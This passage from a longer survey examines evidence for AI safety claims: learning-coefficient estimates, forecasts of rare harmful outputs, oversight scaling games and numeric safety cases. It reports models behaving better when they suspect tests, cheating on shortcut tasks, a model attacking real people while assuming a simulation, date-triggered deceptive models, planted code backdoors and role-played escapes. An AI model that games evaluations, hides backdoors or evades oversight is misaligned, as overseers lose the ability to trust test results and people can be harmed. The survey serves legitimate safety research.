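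Suppose a network could learn either a simple solution or a more accurate one with loss lower by 0.001 and λ higher by 10. The accurate solution has the lower free energy only if 0.001n exceeds 10 log n, which happens once n passes about 117,000. The change is abrupt, with the learner's odds going from about 440 to 1 for the simple solution at 110,000 data points to about 2,000 to 1 for the accurate one at 125,000. The formula omits some smaller terms, but a difference of 5 in these terms between the solutions would move the change by only about 5,500 data points.

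Suppose the developer of the plan-reviewing system tests it at 110,000 data points, gets 30,000 honest answers in a row and continues training. Those tests bound the failure rate of the simple solution, but after 14% more data the learner has moved to the accurate one, which may behave quite differently on some questions. The loss drops by only 0.001, which is easy to overlook. Testing the finished system would avoid this problem, but not if training continues after release, as it must in Buhl and colleagues' safety argument for debate.

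The formula does not show which solution is safer. In *You Are What You Eat* (2025), Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues worry most about a simple, misaligned solution that training finds before the intended one. But they also describe a case, from *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025), where the later solution was worse. Small networks first approached a general method for solving regression problems, then settled on a solution that had memorised the training problems and had a higher estimated λ. Tests on new problems halfway through training would have overestimated how well the final model did on such problems.

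### Estimating λ near a trained network

Exact values of λ are hard to derive even for very simplified networks, as *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) notes. Researchers instead use an estimator introduced by Edmund Lau and colleagues, which explores the weights around the trained ones:

1. Start from the trained weights.
2. Take many small steps of gradient descent with random noise added, and with a pull back towards the starting point.
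3. Record the loss after each step and take the average.
4. Subtract the loss at the trained weights and multiply by a constant, nβ, which also sets how strongly the sampler avoids high losses.

If the loss rises quadratically in a direction, the noise raises the average loss by 1/(2nβ), so the direction contributes 1/2 to the estimate, consistent with the d/2 rule. A direction in which the weights can move without changing the loss contributes nothing. According to *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), a large nβ keeps the sampler near the trained weights but makes the estimate noisier. A small nβ lets the sampler move to a different solution.

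The method recovers the right answer for deep linear networks, where the answer is known from theory, but large language models have no known answer to compare with. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, applied it to Pythia, a family of open language models, using models with up to 6.9 billion weights. They warn that the estimates depend on β, though in theory they should not, and that the estimates are in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of weights.

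Their settings may explain this. With an nβ of 30, an estimate of 100 means that the sampled networks had an average loss 3.3 higher than the trained network. They gave the correct next word, on average, about one twenty-eighth of the probability that the trained network gave it, so they were hardly versions of the same solution. An error in λ also affects any forecast based on the formula. If the example's gap in λ were 100 instead of 10, the preferred solution would change at about 1.4 million data points instead of 117,000.

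### What the estimates have described

Comparisons within one model may still be informative, since an error that stays the same throughout training would not hide a change in λ. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang et al., 2024) tracked λ while training a language model with 3 million weights. The study divided training into five stages at the points where the estimate levelled off, then looked for changes in the model that coincided with these stages. In the first stage, the model learned which words tend to follow which, and in the second it learned common longer phrases. During the third and fourth, it built an *induction circuit*, which continues a repeated sequence. For example, after "the cat" has appeared once, the circuit predicts "cat" when "the" appears again.

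Other training runs of the same model divided in a similar way, as did the training of a network with 50,000 weights on regression problems. This is good evidence that λ tracks real changes, though Hoogland and colleagues already knew about induction circuits and found the matches afterwards, rather than using λ to forecast a change.

A solution with a low λ tolerates large changes to its weights, so it should tolerate having them rounded coarsely. Urdshals and colleagues tested this prediction by finding, for each of many saved copies of a model, the smallest number of allowed values per weight that kept the loss from rising by more than 0.5. Copies with a higher estimated λ needed more values, and the relationship was nearly linear over long stretches of training (R² of 0.98).

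That number is less impressive than it looks, because both quantities tend to rise during training and would correlate even if neither influenced the other. The derivation also predicts a straight line for the number of bits per weight, but Urdshals and colleagues describe fits to the number of values, which grows exponentially with the bits.

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), at the University of California, Los Angeles, ran a more demanding check in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. They studied how a Pythia model with a billion weights closes nested brackets. They switched off each of its 144 components in turn to measure how much the predictions changed, and tested whether the components that mattered most were also those whose weights the data constrained most tightly.

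At the end of training, the two rankings agreed to some extent, with a correlation of 0.64, but this fell to 0.16 when the brackets appeared in natural text. Across 154 saved copies of the model, changes in a measure of curvature (how steeply the loss rises around the weights) had a typical correlation of 0.51 with changes in a component's importance. Most of this correlation came from a trend common to the whole model. When Ji and colleagues replaced each component's importance with the median for all components, the correlation was still 0.50.

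They also confirmed the problem with the sampler. At standard settings, it moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. When they kept the samples close enough to preserve the predictions, ordinary curvature accounted for nearly all of the estimate, and the next correction was typically 0.03% of it. But λ is supposed to capture features that curvature misses. In Hoogland and colleagues' regression model, measures of curvature had not clearly revealed the stages.

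The wandering sampler's estimates still followed the model's progress in learning how far back the last unclosed bracket was, which none of the more careful measurements did. The sampler may be detecting useful structure without measuring λ. Ji and colleagues studied one model and one artificial task, so the comparison could come out differently for other models or tasks.

### Susceptibilities and predictions tested by retraining

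The same sampling can show how training data affect a model. A *susceptibility* measures how much some quantity, averaged over the weights near the trained ones, would change if one training example counted slightly more. Nobody has to retrain the model to estimate it. For a quantity φ and a training example z, it is

−Cov(φ, loss on z − average training loss),

where the covariance is taken over the sampled weights. Suppose φ is the loss on a set of hard test questions, and the sampled networks that do badly on z also tend to do badly on those questions. The susceptibility is then negative, so giving z more weight should lower the loss on the hard questions.

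Researchers can use susceptibilities simply to describe a model. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) grouped words in context by their susceptibilities in a Pythia model with 14 million weights and found 510 clusters, including one of capital letters within capitalised words. Most clusters in a random sample of 30 had a single theme that fitted over 90% of their members.

Researchers make predictions by running the calculation backwards. They choose the change they want and solve for the smallest reweighting of the training data that should produce it. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) tests this method, which it calls patterning, by retraining models on the reweighted data.

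Their first target was the induction circuit in the 3-million-weight language model. Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to find the words most closely tied to the circuit, then trained four models at each of four settings, with those words counting zero, one, two or four times as much as normal. As predicted, the circuit barely formed when the words counted for zero, and it formed earlier and more strongly when they counted double or quadruple. But anyone who knew what the circuit does could have guessed this, because a model gains little from learning to continue repeated sequences when those words don't count.

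The next prediction was harder to guess. Wang and Murfet trained small networks to decide whether strings of parentheses were properly nested. The training data fitted two rules equally well because it contained no strings on which they disagreed. The *Nested* rule accepts only properly nested strings, while the *Equal-Count* rule accepts any string with as many opening as closing parentheses, including ")(". When tested on strings where the rules disagreed, networks trained on the original data classified an average of 31% correctly by the Nested rule, and most individual networks clearly followed one rule or the other.

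Wang and Murfet then added strings that both rules reject but that, according to the susceptibilities, should raise the λ of the Nested solution. The Bayesian formula implies that training should then favour Equal-Count, and all 100 retrained networks learned that rule. The average fell to 0.4%. A different set of added strings, meant to favour Nested, raised it to 49.7%.

The retraining worked, but the explanation for it held up less well. The second set of strings was supposed to raise the λ of the Equal-Count solution. Instead, the estimates of λ fell for every solution, most of all for Nested. The balance between the solutions still moved in the intended direction, which may be why the retraining worked. Wang and Murfet suggest that the added data changed the training set too much for a calculation that assumes tiny changes.

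In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) scaled the method up to a reward model with 9 billion weights. Such models often prefer long or elaborately formatted answers, a bias that any system trained on their scores can exploit. To reduce this bias, the team reweighted 74,508 training examples, each a pair of answers with one marked as better. The reward model's accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on pairs where the wrong answer was longer or more formatted, but fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on pairs where the right answer was longer or more formatted. Overall accuracy stayed at about 66%, so the model relied less on style but was no better at recognising good answers.

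The team tried several targets and strengths and chose among them using the same benchmark on which it reports the 14-point gain, so the gain was not a forecast. The chosen strength was far outside the range where the theory applies, and Wang and colleagues say that the theory provided only the direction of the change. The sampling took about 2,000 hours on high-end processors, while a rival method that needs no retraining gained up to 13.2 points on a different model.

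The weights did lead to one clear prediction, about a side effect of the reweighting. On harmless questions that a model should answer instead of refusing, accuracy fell by 44 points when the right answer was the longer one. Judging by the weights, the likely cause was that the reweighting had made 2,112 pairs count for little. In these pairs, the rejected answer was a short refusal and the preferred one was much longer. Restoring their normal weight and retraining reduced the fall to 13 points, and the reduction in bias remained. The reweighted data also reduced the bias in models from the same family with 2 billion and 27 billion parameters, but had little effect on a model from another family.

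These results partly answer the worry about the sampler. Estimates of λ and of susceptibilities both assume that the sampler explores the right region, and Wang and colleagues concede that its behaviour there is not well understood theoretically. Retraining does not depend on that assumption. If the susceptibilities had been noise, reweighting the data to match them would probably not have produced the intended effects.

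### Bayesian learning and gradient descent

The main objection is that Watanabe's theorems concern Bayesian learners, and nobody trains large networks that way. Gradient descent follows a single path through the possible weights. Applying the free energy formula to it requires assuming that gradient descent tends to reach the solutions a Bayesian learner would favour, in roughly the same order. Wang and Murfet call this a hypothesis with some support. Even if it is true, the n in the formula counts data points for a Bayesian learner, and there is no known way to convert it into steps of gradient descent. A developer therefore could not use the figure of 117,000 to decide when to repeat a safety test.

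Supporters reply mainly with experiments. Hoogland and colleagues cite work on small autoencoders, networks trained to reproduce their input. Under both Bayesian learning and gradient descent, these networks switched suddenly between ways of encoding the input, and the estimated λ jumped as well. The regression networks that memorised their training problems moved from a lower λ to a higher one, as the formula suggests. The parentheses networks shifted in the predicted direction under ordinary gradient descent.

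However, the parentheses experiment also counts against a close match between gradient descent and Bayesian learning. Both rules fit the training data perfectly, so a Bayesian learner's choice would depend mainly on λ. With 100,000 data points, a gap of 1 in λ would favour the simpler rule by about 100,000 to 1. Unless the two rules had almost equal values of λ, nearly every network trained on the original data should have learned the same rule. Instead, some learned one and some the other, depending on their random starting weights and the order of the data. λ therefore seems to be one of several influences on which rule gradient descent learns.

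One could also drop the bridging assumption and still measure λ, which describes the loss around a set of weights regardless of how training reached them. But then a solution's low λ would no longer be a reason to expect training to find it.

The basic theorems apply even less directly to reinforcement learning, because they assume that the data are independent draws from a fixed source, whereas a model in reinforcement learning affects its own data through its actions. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues list this as a further challenge. A model engaged in exploration hacking would choose its data in order to influence what it learned.

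### Does alignment need this kind of understanding?

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that it does. Two networks can do equally well in training but compute their answers differently, as with the two rules for parentheses, and then behave differently on new inputs. Most alignment methods work by changing the training data, which affects a network's internal workings only indirectly. Human values involve many exceptions and edge cases, so a rough approximation to them may be simpler than the intended behaviour. Learning that favours simplicity may then produce the approximation, even if the intended behaviour fits the data best. They conclude that nobody can be confident in an advanced system without understanding how data shape its internal structure and how that structure determines its behaviour in new situations.

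They also discuss the opposing view that empirical methods may be enough, since machine learning reached its present state with almost no theory of this kind and current alignment methods might go on working. They reply that theory becomes necessary when engineers push a technology far outside normal conditions. People built the early steam engines by trial and error, but as pressures and temperatures rose, fatal accidents led to government investigations, and making the engines safe required thermodynamics. The comparison supports the need for some theory, but doesn't show that singular learning theory is the right one. It also fits their case a little awkwardly, because the fatal accidents happened before engineers used thermodynamics to make the engines safe.

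Another objection is that the necessary understanding may be out of reach, so effort should go into safeguards around deployed systems. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues admit that this is quite plausible, but they point to recent success in finding interpretable structure inside large models, and to astronomers who worked out the interior of stars they could never visit.

In the parentheses experiment, an evaluator who thought of trying ")(" could distinguish the two rules with a few such questions and no theory. For a system meant to follow thousands of pages of guidance, nobody can list every question on which a shortcut and the intended behaviour would differ, and a theory might help find them. But in the patterning experiments, the researchers already knew about the circuit, the rival rules or the bias before they measured anything. A sceptic could reasonably ask for a case in which λ or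 susceptibilities revealed a dangerous shortcut that ordinary testing had missed.

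## Extrapolating from tests: rarer failures and stronger models

Even testers who know which questions to ask cannot ask enough of them to rule out rare failures. If the plan-reviewing system gives 10,000 honest answers in a row, the 3/n bound still allows up to 300,000 dishonest answers in a billion uses. The developer may also want to know whether a weaker overseer could supervise a model more capable than any that exists today. Researchers have approached both problems by fitting a curve to test results and extending it beyond the last data point. The bridging assumption is that the pattern of behaviour in the tested range continues outside it.

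### Forecasting the worst of many queries

A model that refuses a dangerous request in one test might not refuse it every time. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a query produces the unwanted behaviour its *elicitation probability*. They can measure very small elicitation probabilities without waiting for a failure, because a language model computes a probability for each possible next word. Multiplying the probabilities of the words in a particular harmful answer gives the probability of that answer. Much of the risk in a large deployment comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, so they try to forecast how high those will be.

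They use *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest or smallest of many random quantities, such as the worst flood in a century. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the one called Gumbel and apply it to a transformed version of the elicitation probability, −log(−log p). The result is a power law,

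−log Q(n) = c/nᵏ,

where Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. They fit c and k to the ten highest scores in the test set.

Suppose the highest elicitation probability is 10⁻⁶ among 100 queries and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000. The tenfold increase in queries reduces the size of the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. Under the power law, each further tenfold increase reduces it by a third of its current size.

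| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability to expect |
|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (tested) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 |
| 1,000,000,000 | nearly 1 in 2 |

A large set of queries can be likely to produce at least one harmful answer even if each query is unlikely to. If 100,000 queries each have a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, there is a 63% chance that at least one will.

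To check their forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They fitted the curve to between 100 and 1,000 of these and forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others, 10 to 900 times as many. They compared the results with a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of using only the highest ones. The table gives the typical factor by which each method was wrong.

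| Quantity forecast | Extreme value method | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 50 | 250 |
| Share of queries above a chosen threshold | 6 to 7 | 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 test queries | 20 | 300 |

The average error was a factor of 50, although 72% of the forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten. If both figures describe the same set of forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. A developer would care most about the forecasts that were too low. The extreme value method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time and the bell curve 72% of the time.

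The errors were much smaller when the probabilities were larger. In one experiment, the team sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the forecasts of the highest probability were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5. In another, they varied the instructions that developers give a model and measured how often it chose an answer that would increase its power, keep it running or copy its weights elsewhere. When no test instruction had made the bad answer more likely than not, the typical error was again a factor of about 1.5. But the second experiment used short multiple-choice questions written by a model, and a model may behave differently in a long task.

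This is fairly strong evidence for the curve within the range Jones and colleagues checked, because they had the true answers to compare with. It is weaker evidence for forecasts about a billion uses. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion means extrapolating by a factor of a million, while their experiments went up to factors of about a thousand. They describe the longer forecast as only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot, but on that plot it is twice as far. They also found in a related experiment that the method's tendency to overestimate grew with the length of the forecast. A curve fitted to ten points is also sensitive to each of them. In the example above, if the worst of 1,000 test queries had an elicitation probability of one in 30,000 instead of one in 10,000, the forecast for 100,000 queries would drop from one in 60 to about one in 310.

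The experiments also drew the test queries and the later queries from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when users change their requests, though they note that attackers adapt to the model and that people find new uses for it.

Developers could instead search for failures, by optimising prompts or retraining the model until it misbehaves. Jones and colleagues point out that such a search can find failures too rare to matter in practice, or miss common ones by searching in the wrong place. Using both a search and a forecast makes sense because they would fail for different reasons.

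### Estimates from inside the network

A curve fitted to a model's outputs cannot predict a failure whose trigger is unlike anything in the tests. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. If none of the test queries suggested that date, the ten highest scores would show no sign of the problem. The undetectable backdoors that Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues constructed are an extreme case.

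Hilton works at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that hopes to estimate the probability of such an output from the network's internal workings. Proving that the output never occurs is probably infeasible, so ARC looks for *heuristic arguments*, which are reasoned estimates without proof. Mathematicians often use them. For example, about one number in log N is prime near a large number N. If you treat "n is prime" and "n + 2 is prime" as independent, both should hold for about one number in (log N)². Adding up these probabilities for every n below a million gives about 6,200 such pairs, but there are 8,169. The estimate is low because the two events are related. If n is odd, for instance, so is n + 2. Correcting for divisibility by 2, 3, 5 and so on raises the estimate to about 8,250.

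A heuristic argument thus assumes independence until somebody finds a reason to correct that assumption. Its weakness is that people may have missed important reasons.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested both this idea and a more conventional one on very small language models with one, two or four layers. Wu and Hilton defined eight sources of random text, such as strings of Spanish words or computer code, and asked how often the model's top choice for the next word would be a particular rare word. The words they picked were the top choice between once in 100,000 and once in a billion times. They established the true frequencies with about 4.3 billion samples, then allowed each method only 65,536 runs of the model.

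The conventional method, *importance sampling*, draws random text from a new source that makes the rare word more common, then corrects for the change. If the new source produces some text 1,000 times as often as the original did, each occurrence of that text gets a weight of 1/1,000. Wu and Hilton used the network's gradients, which measure how its output responds to small changes in the input, to find text more likely to produce the rare word.

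The heuristic method splits the network's final internal state into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. It can then pair every sampled first part with every sampled second part, which turns 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. Suppose a word appears only when both parts are extreme, and each part is extreme in one of every 10,000 samples. The method estimates the word's probability as one in 100 million. But uncorrelated parts can still tend to be extreme together, and if they always are, the true probability is one in 10,000.

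Both methods beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling generally did better than the heuristic method. But importance sampling has to find examples of the failure, so it would probably miss the model that won't fail until 2032. Wu and Hilton remained interested in the heuristic method because it might work where that search fails. If developers could estimate the probability of a catastrophe without an example of one, they could train the model to lower that estimate. But the estimate would then be a proxy reward, and the model could lower it by making the two parts depend on each other in a way the estimator doesn't account for.

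The experiment was also easier than the real problem. The text sources had exact mathematical definitions, and the output of interest was a single word. Wu and Hilton adjusted the raw estimates using a formula fitted to known frequencies, but nobody would know the frequency of a catastrophe that has never happened.

ARC narrowed its goal in 2025 and has since concentrated on estimating properties of a network's outputs more efficiently than random sampling can, according to *competing with sampling*, a summary of its research agenda. *Heuristic explanations*, an outside description of the work, adds that the estimates should be certifiably at least as accurate as sampling. ARC can check whether its methods meet this standard on small problems before anyone applies them to dangerous ones.

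ARC reports unusually fast conceptual and theoretical progress in 2025 and has developed fairly general methods that are competitive with sampling for estimating averages of random products. These results do not yet give a probability for any catastrophic output of a large model. In *returning to arc*, ARC's returning executive director calls the programme "an ambitious bet" and plans to spend six months driving it forward.

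A less ambitious approach is to divide a rare event into steps. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) scores how close the model is to the unwanted output and multiplies the probabilities of reaching each level of the score from the one below. A one-in-a-billion event then becomes nine steps with a one-in-ten chance each, and a modest number of samples is enough to estimate each chance. The method needs a score that rises gradually towards the failure, which may not exist if the model's trigger is either present or absent.

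### Supervising a stronger opponent

Extrapolating to stronger models is harder to check, because nobody can sample from a model that does not exist. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat supervision as a game between an overseer, called the Guard, and a usually more capable AI that tries to get past it, called Houdini. They rate both with the Elo system from chess, in which the Guard's chance of winning is

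1/(1 + 10^((H − G)/400)),

where G and H are the two players' ratings at that particular game. With equal ratings the Guard wins half the time, and if Houdini is 400 points ahead, the Guard wins one game in 11.

Engels and colleagues then relate skill at the game to general ability, which they measure with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Their curve has three straight pieces. Below some level of general ability g₁, a model can't play the game properly and its game rating stays flat. Between g₁ and g₂, the game rating rises by α points for each point of general ability. Above g₂, the model already plays as well as possible, and the game rating is flat again.

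Engels and colleagues tried this on a simple counting game in which two players take turns adding a number from 1 to 4 to a running total, and the first to reach 21 wins. Language models wrote programs to play it, and the programs' ratings followed the expected shape, including the upper plateau once models found the perfect strategy. They then had models play four games that stand in for oversight. The last column of the table gives the estimated chance that oversight succeeds when the strongest AI is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability.

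| Game | What the overseer has to do | Effect of more general ability | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify a hidden opponent in a group | Helps both sides, the overseer more | 13.5% |
| Debate | Choose the true answer after hearing both sides | Helps the judge, not the debaters | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Detect a flaw planted in a program | Helps both sides, the attacker more | 10.0% |
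| Wargames | Stop an AI escaping in a role-played story | Helps the overseer, not the AI | 9.4% |

Debate has the highest figure but not an encouraging one, since a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time.

The estimates can be applied to *nested oversight*, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose each point of general ability adds one point to both game ratings, and the Guard is rated 400 points above a Houdini of equal general ability. If Houdini's general ability is 400 points higher than the Guard's, a single step succeeds 50% of the time. With two steps of 200 points, each succeeds 76% of the time and both succeed 58% of the time. If the Guard has no advantage at equal ability, splitting the same gap into two steps lowers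 the chance of success from 9% to 6%.

Multiplying the chances assumes that failures at different steps are unrelated. But if the first overseer wrongly approves a model, that model becomes the next overseer and may deliberately approve a successor it should reject. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that dependence between steps could compound errors, and they tested only single steps.

The percentages are extrapolated from fitted lines to a 400-point gap, but the 14 models in the study spanned only 274 points, from 1,103 to 1,377. The calculation also assumes that ratings keep rising in straight lines and don't level off at the top, as they did in the counting game. Jones and colleagues could compare their forecasts with tens of thousands of further queries, but these figures had no such check.

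The results for Backdoor Code show why the straight lines might bend. More capable models won more often as attackers because they more often produced a program that worked. When a planted flaw worked, more capable models were no better at hiding it. The attackers' line could therefore flatten once models nearly always write working code, or steepen if later models also learn to hide the flaws, and the fitted slope can't be used to predict which will happen.

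The flat lines are just as hard to interpret. In Wargames, stronger models were no better at escaping, even after Engels and colleagues changed the rules to try to reward skill. They caution that acting out an escape in a story is very different from carrying one out. All the models were also playing an assigned role, and Claude 3.5 Haiku often refused to play it. The ratings therefore measure a mixture of skill and willingness, and a stronger model with its own reasons to evade oversight might have more of both.

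### When models suspect a test

Extending either kind of curve assumes that models behave in tests as they will later. The UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving AI are weakening, some faster than expected.

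A model that considers this possibility may not act on it, but if it does, test results could greatly understate the risk. Suppose a model always behaves well when it suspects a test, which happens in 96% of tests and never in real use. If it passes 10,000 tests, only the 400 in which it suspected nothing are evidence about real use. The upper bound on the failure rate then rises from three in 10,000 to three in 400, which allows 7.5 million failures in a billion uses instead of 300,000.

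In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) distinguishes awareness of a test from *evaluation invariance*, which means that a model behaves the same way whether or not it believes it is being tested. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Mythos 5.2 during automated audits and judged that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. As cheema points out, this figure doesn't show whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much.

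In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong writer peralice (2026) reports a small experiment on how much models' behaviour changes when they are told they are being tested. peralice gave models a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, but the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only fell from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used one task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

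A model can also look less safe than it is if it misunderstands what a test is for. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) at OpenAI compared how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured improved its results, and telling it a false purpose for the test worsened them. This may explain the apparent conflict with Fable 5.2, since peralice's added line mentioned behaviour and so revealed part of the test's purpose.

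A model's suspicion that it is being tested therefore weakens the evidence from good behaviour more than the evidence from bad behaviour. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation at UK AISI, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran simulated versions of the incident. The model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

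Good behaviour is harder to interpret. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), newer models did better than Mythos 5 in this kind of test, but Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether this was due to better training or awareness of being evaluated. We would expect the same clean results under either explanation, so they give almost no evidence for one over the other. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its assessment that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

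A fivefold change like the one in Fable 5.2 is smaller than the typical error that Jones and colleagues found in forecasts of rare failures, which was a factor of 50. But these forecasting errors go in both directions, and larger test sets reduce them. A model that behaves better whenever it suspects a test would lower every measured failure rate, and a larger test set would not correct this.

The oversight curves face a more basic threat. If peralice's result holds up, Fable 5.2 reacts to being told about a test in a way that its predecessor did not. Anyone who fits a line to models that don't react and extends it to models that do assumes that this change makes no difference. The bridging assumption is then least reliable for the strongest models, which the line is supposed to describe.

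### Signs that a curve has stopped holding

Developers can set conditions in advance under which they will stop trusting a forecast. Jones and colleagues suggest also measuring elicitation probabilities during real use. On the invented curve from earlier, only one query in a million should have an elicitation probability above one in 15. If the curve holds, there is about a 1% chance that any of the first 10,000 real queries will exceed that level. One such query would be good reason to pause and refit the curve, and several would show that real use differs from the tests. Developers can also check the forecast before release by fitting the curve to the five highest scores and then to the twenty highest. If the two forecasts differ widely, the tests have probably not reached the part of the distribution where the power law applies.

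Evaluators need to check separately for changes in how a model responds to tests. Hsu and Arnesen say that OpenAI has started to directly track the gap between how models behave in tests and in real use. If the gap changes from one model to the next, the company can't reuse an old correction. Evaluators can also run the same questions with and without clues that the model is being tested, and report the failure rates separately. A clear difference between the rates would mean that a single curve combines two kinds of behaviour.

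For oversight, researchers can fit the lines without the strongest models, then check whether the lines predict those models' results. Suppose the lines put Houdini 100 points ahead, so the Guard should win 36% of games, or 18 out of 50. If the Guard wins only 8, the ratings are almost certainly wrong, because a result that bad would happen less than once in 500 times if they were right. Models released since April 2025 are stronger than those Engels and colleagues used, so anyone could now run this test on the lines they published. The test should include models trained to evade oversight, not just models told to, since Engels and colleagues regard training as more realistic.

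None of these checks would give advance warning of the model that waits until 2032 to misbehave. Before then, its elicitation probabilities would stay on the curve, and its behavior in tests would match its behavior in real use.

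## Putting a number on a safety case for frontier AI

Somebody has to judge the theorems, tests and forecasts together and decide whether a system is safe enough to use. One proposal is to give every part of the safety case a probability and use these to calculate how confident to be in the conclusion. When researchers tried this on part of a safety case for a language model, using illustrative inputs, one method gave 17% confidence and another gave zero. Anthropic publishes arguments of this kind about its own models and states its conclusions in words such as "very low".

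### Seven judgements behind one claim

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, started from an existing template for arguing that an AI system cannot do serious harm through cyberattacks. A developer can test a model on known kinds of attack, but not on kinds that nobody has invented yet. For those, Barrett and colleagues sketched a fallback in which the developer takes the system offline within seven days if a new kind of AI-assisted attack appears, which should keep losses below $1 billion.

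The seven days consist of one to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to shut the system down. For each step, they assigned one probability to the claim given its evidence and another to a *side-claim*, an assumption that must hold for the evidence to count. For the shutdown step, the evidence is a successful drill, and the side-claim is that the drill resembled a real emergency.

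| Step | Claim, given the evidence | Side-claim | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the attack within one day | 60% | 80% | 48% |
| Revise the safety case within five days | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Shut the system down within one day | 80% | 70% | 56% |

A seventh probability, 80%, is for the side-claim that no time passes between the steps. Multiplying the three products together with this 80% gives 17%, which is correct if the seven judgements are independent.

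The more cautious method subtracts the sum of the doubts from 100%. The doubts add up to 40 + 20 + 10 + 10 + 20 + 30 + 20 = 150%, and since confidence cannot be negative, the result is zero. Barrett and colleagues say this method also assumes independence, but it gives a minimum confidence that holds however the doubts are related, as Littlewood and Povyakalo's rule for two channels does. A result of zero therefore means that the seven figures do not guarantee any confidence above zero, not that the claim is false.

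For 95% confidence in this small piece of the argument, each of the seven probabilities would have to be about 99.3%. The two methods give the same figure here because their results differ little when doubts are small.

### Fifty experts from one model

To estimate the probabilities, Barrett and colleagues tried a version of the *Delphi method*, in which experts give separate estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. They had no access to human experts, so they used GPT-4o-mini, a language model, to simulate 50 experts in 40 roles, such as futurist or macroeconomist. The simulated panel had up to five rounds to agree. The final average gave more weight to experts whose answers had changed least.

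They first tried the panel on 100 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated than the website's human forecasters. For example, events it called 70% likely happened closer to 70% of the time. But a forecaster could be perfectly calibrated and still be no help with any particular question, simply by giving every question the same probability, equal to the overall share of "yes" outcomes.

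The panel then estimated the probability that each of eight objections to the cyber template was right. It gave seven of them between 62% and 73%, including 71% for the objection that cyber risks may outpace monitoring. It gave 19% to the eighth, that models might scheme to get past fine-tuning. If the objections were independent, the chance that none was right would be about one in 3,700. Barrett and colleagues expect developers to deal with most of the objections before finishing a real safety case, and did not use these estimates in the 17% calculation.

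When they ran the procedure ten times, the estimates typically varied by only four to seven percentage points. This shows the method is repeatable, but the panel's fifty copies of one model have the same training and can easily make the same mistake. The question about scheming also required an AI model to judge whether AI models would deceive their developers.

Surveys of people can also be weak evidence. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined a survey about model use that Anthropic had cited in an argument about automated research, and concluded that the results gave "little evidence about the level of overall risk". Its reasons included the sample size, the survey's framing, and its own earlier research showing how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions.

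### Why a more careful argument can score lower

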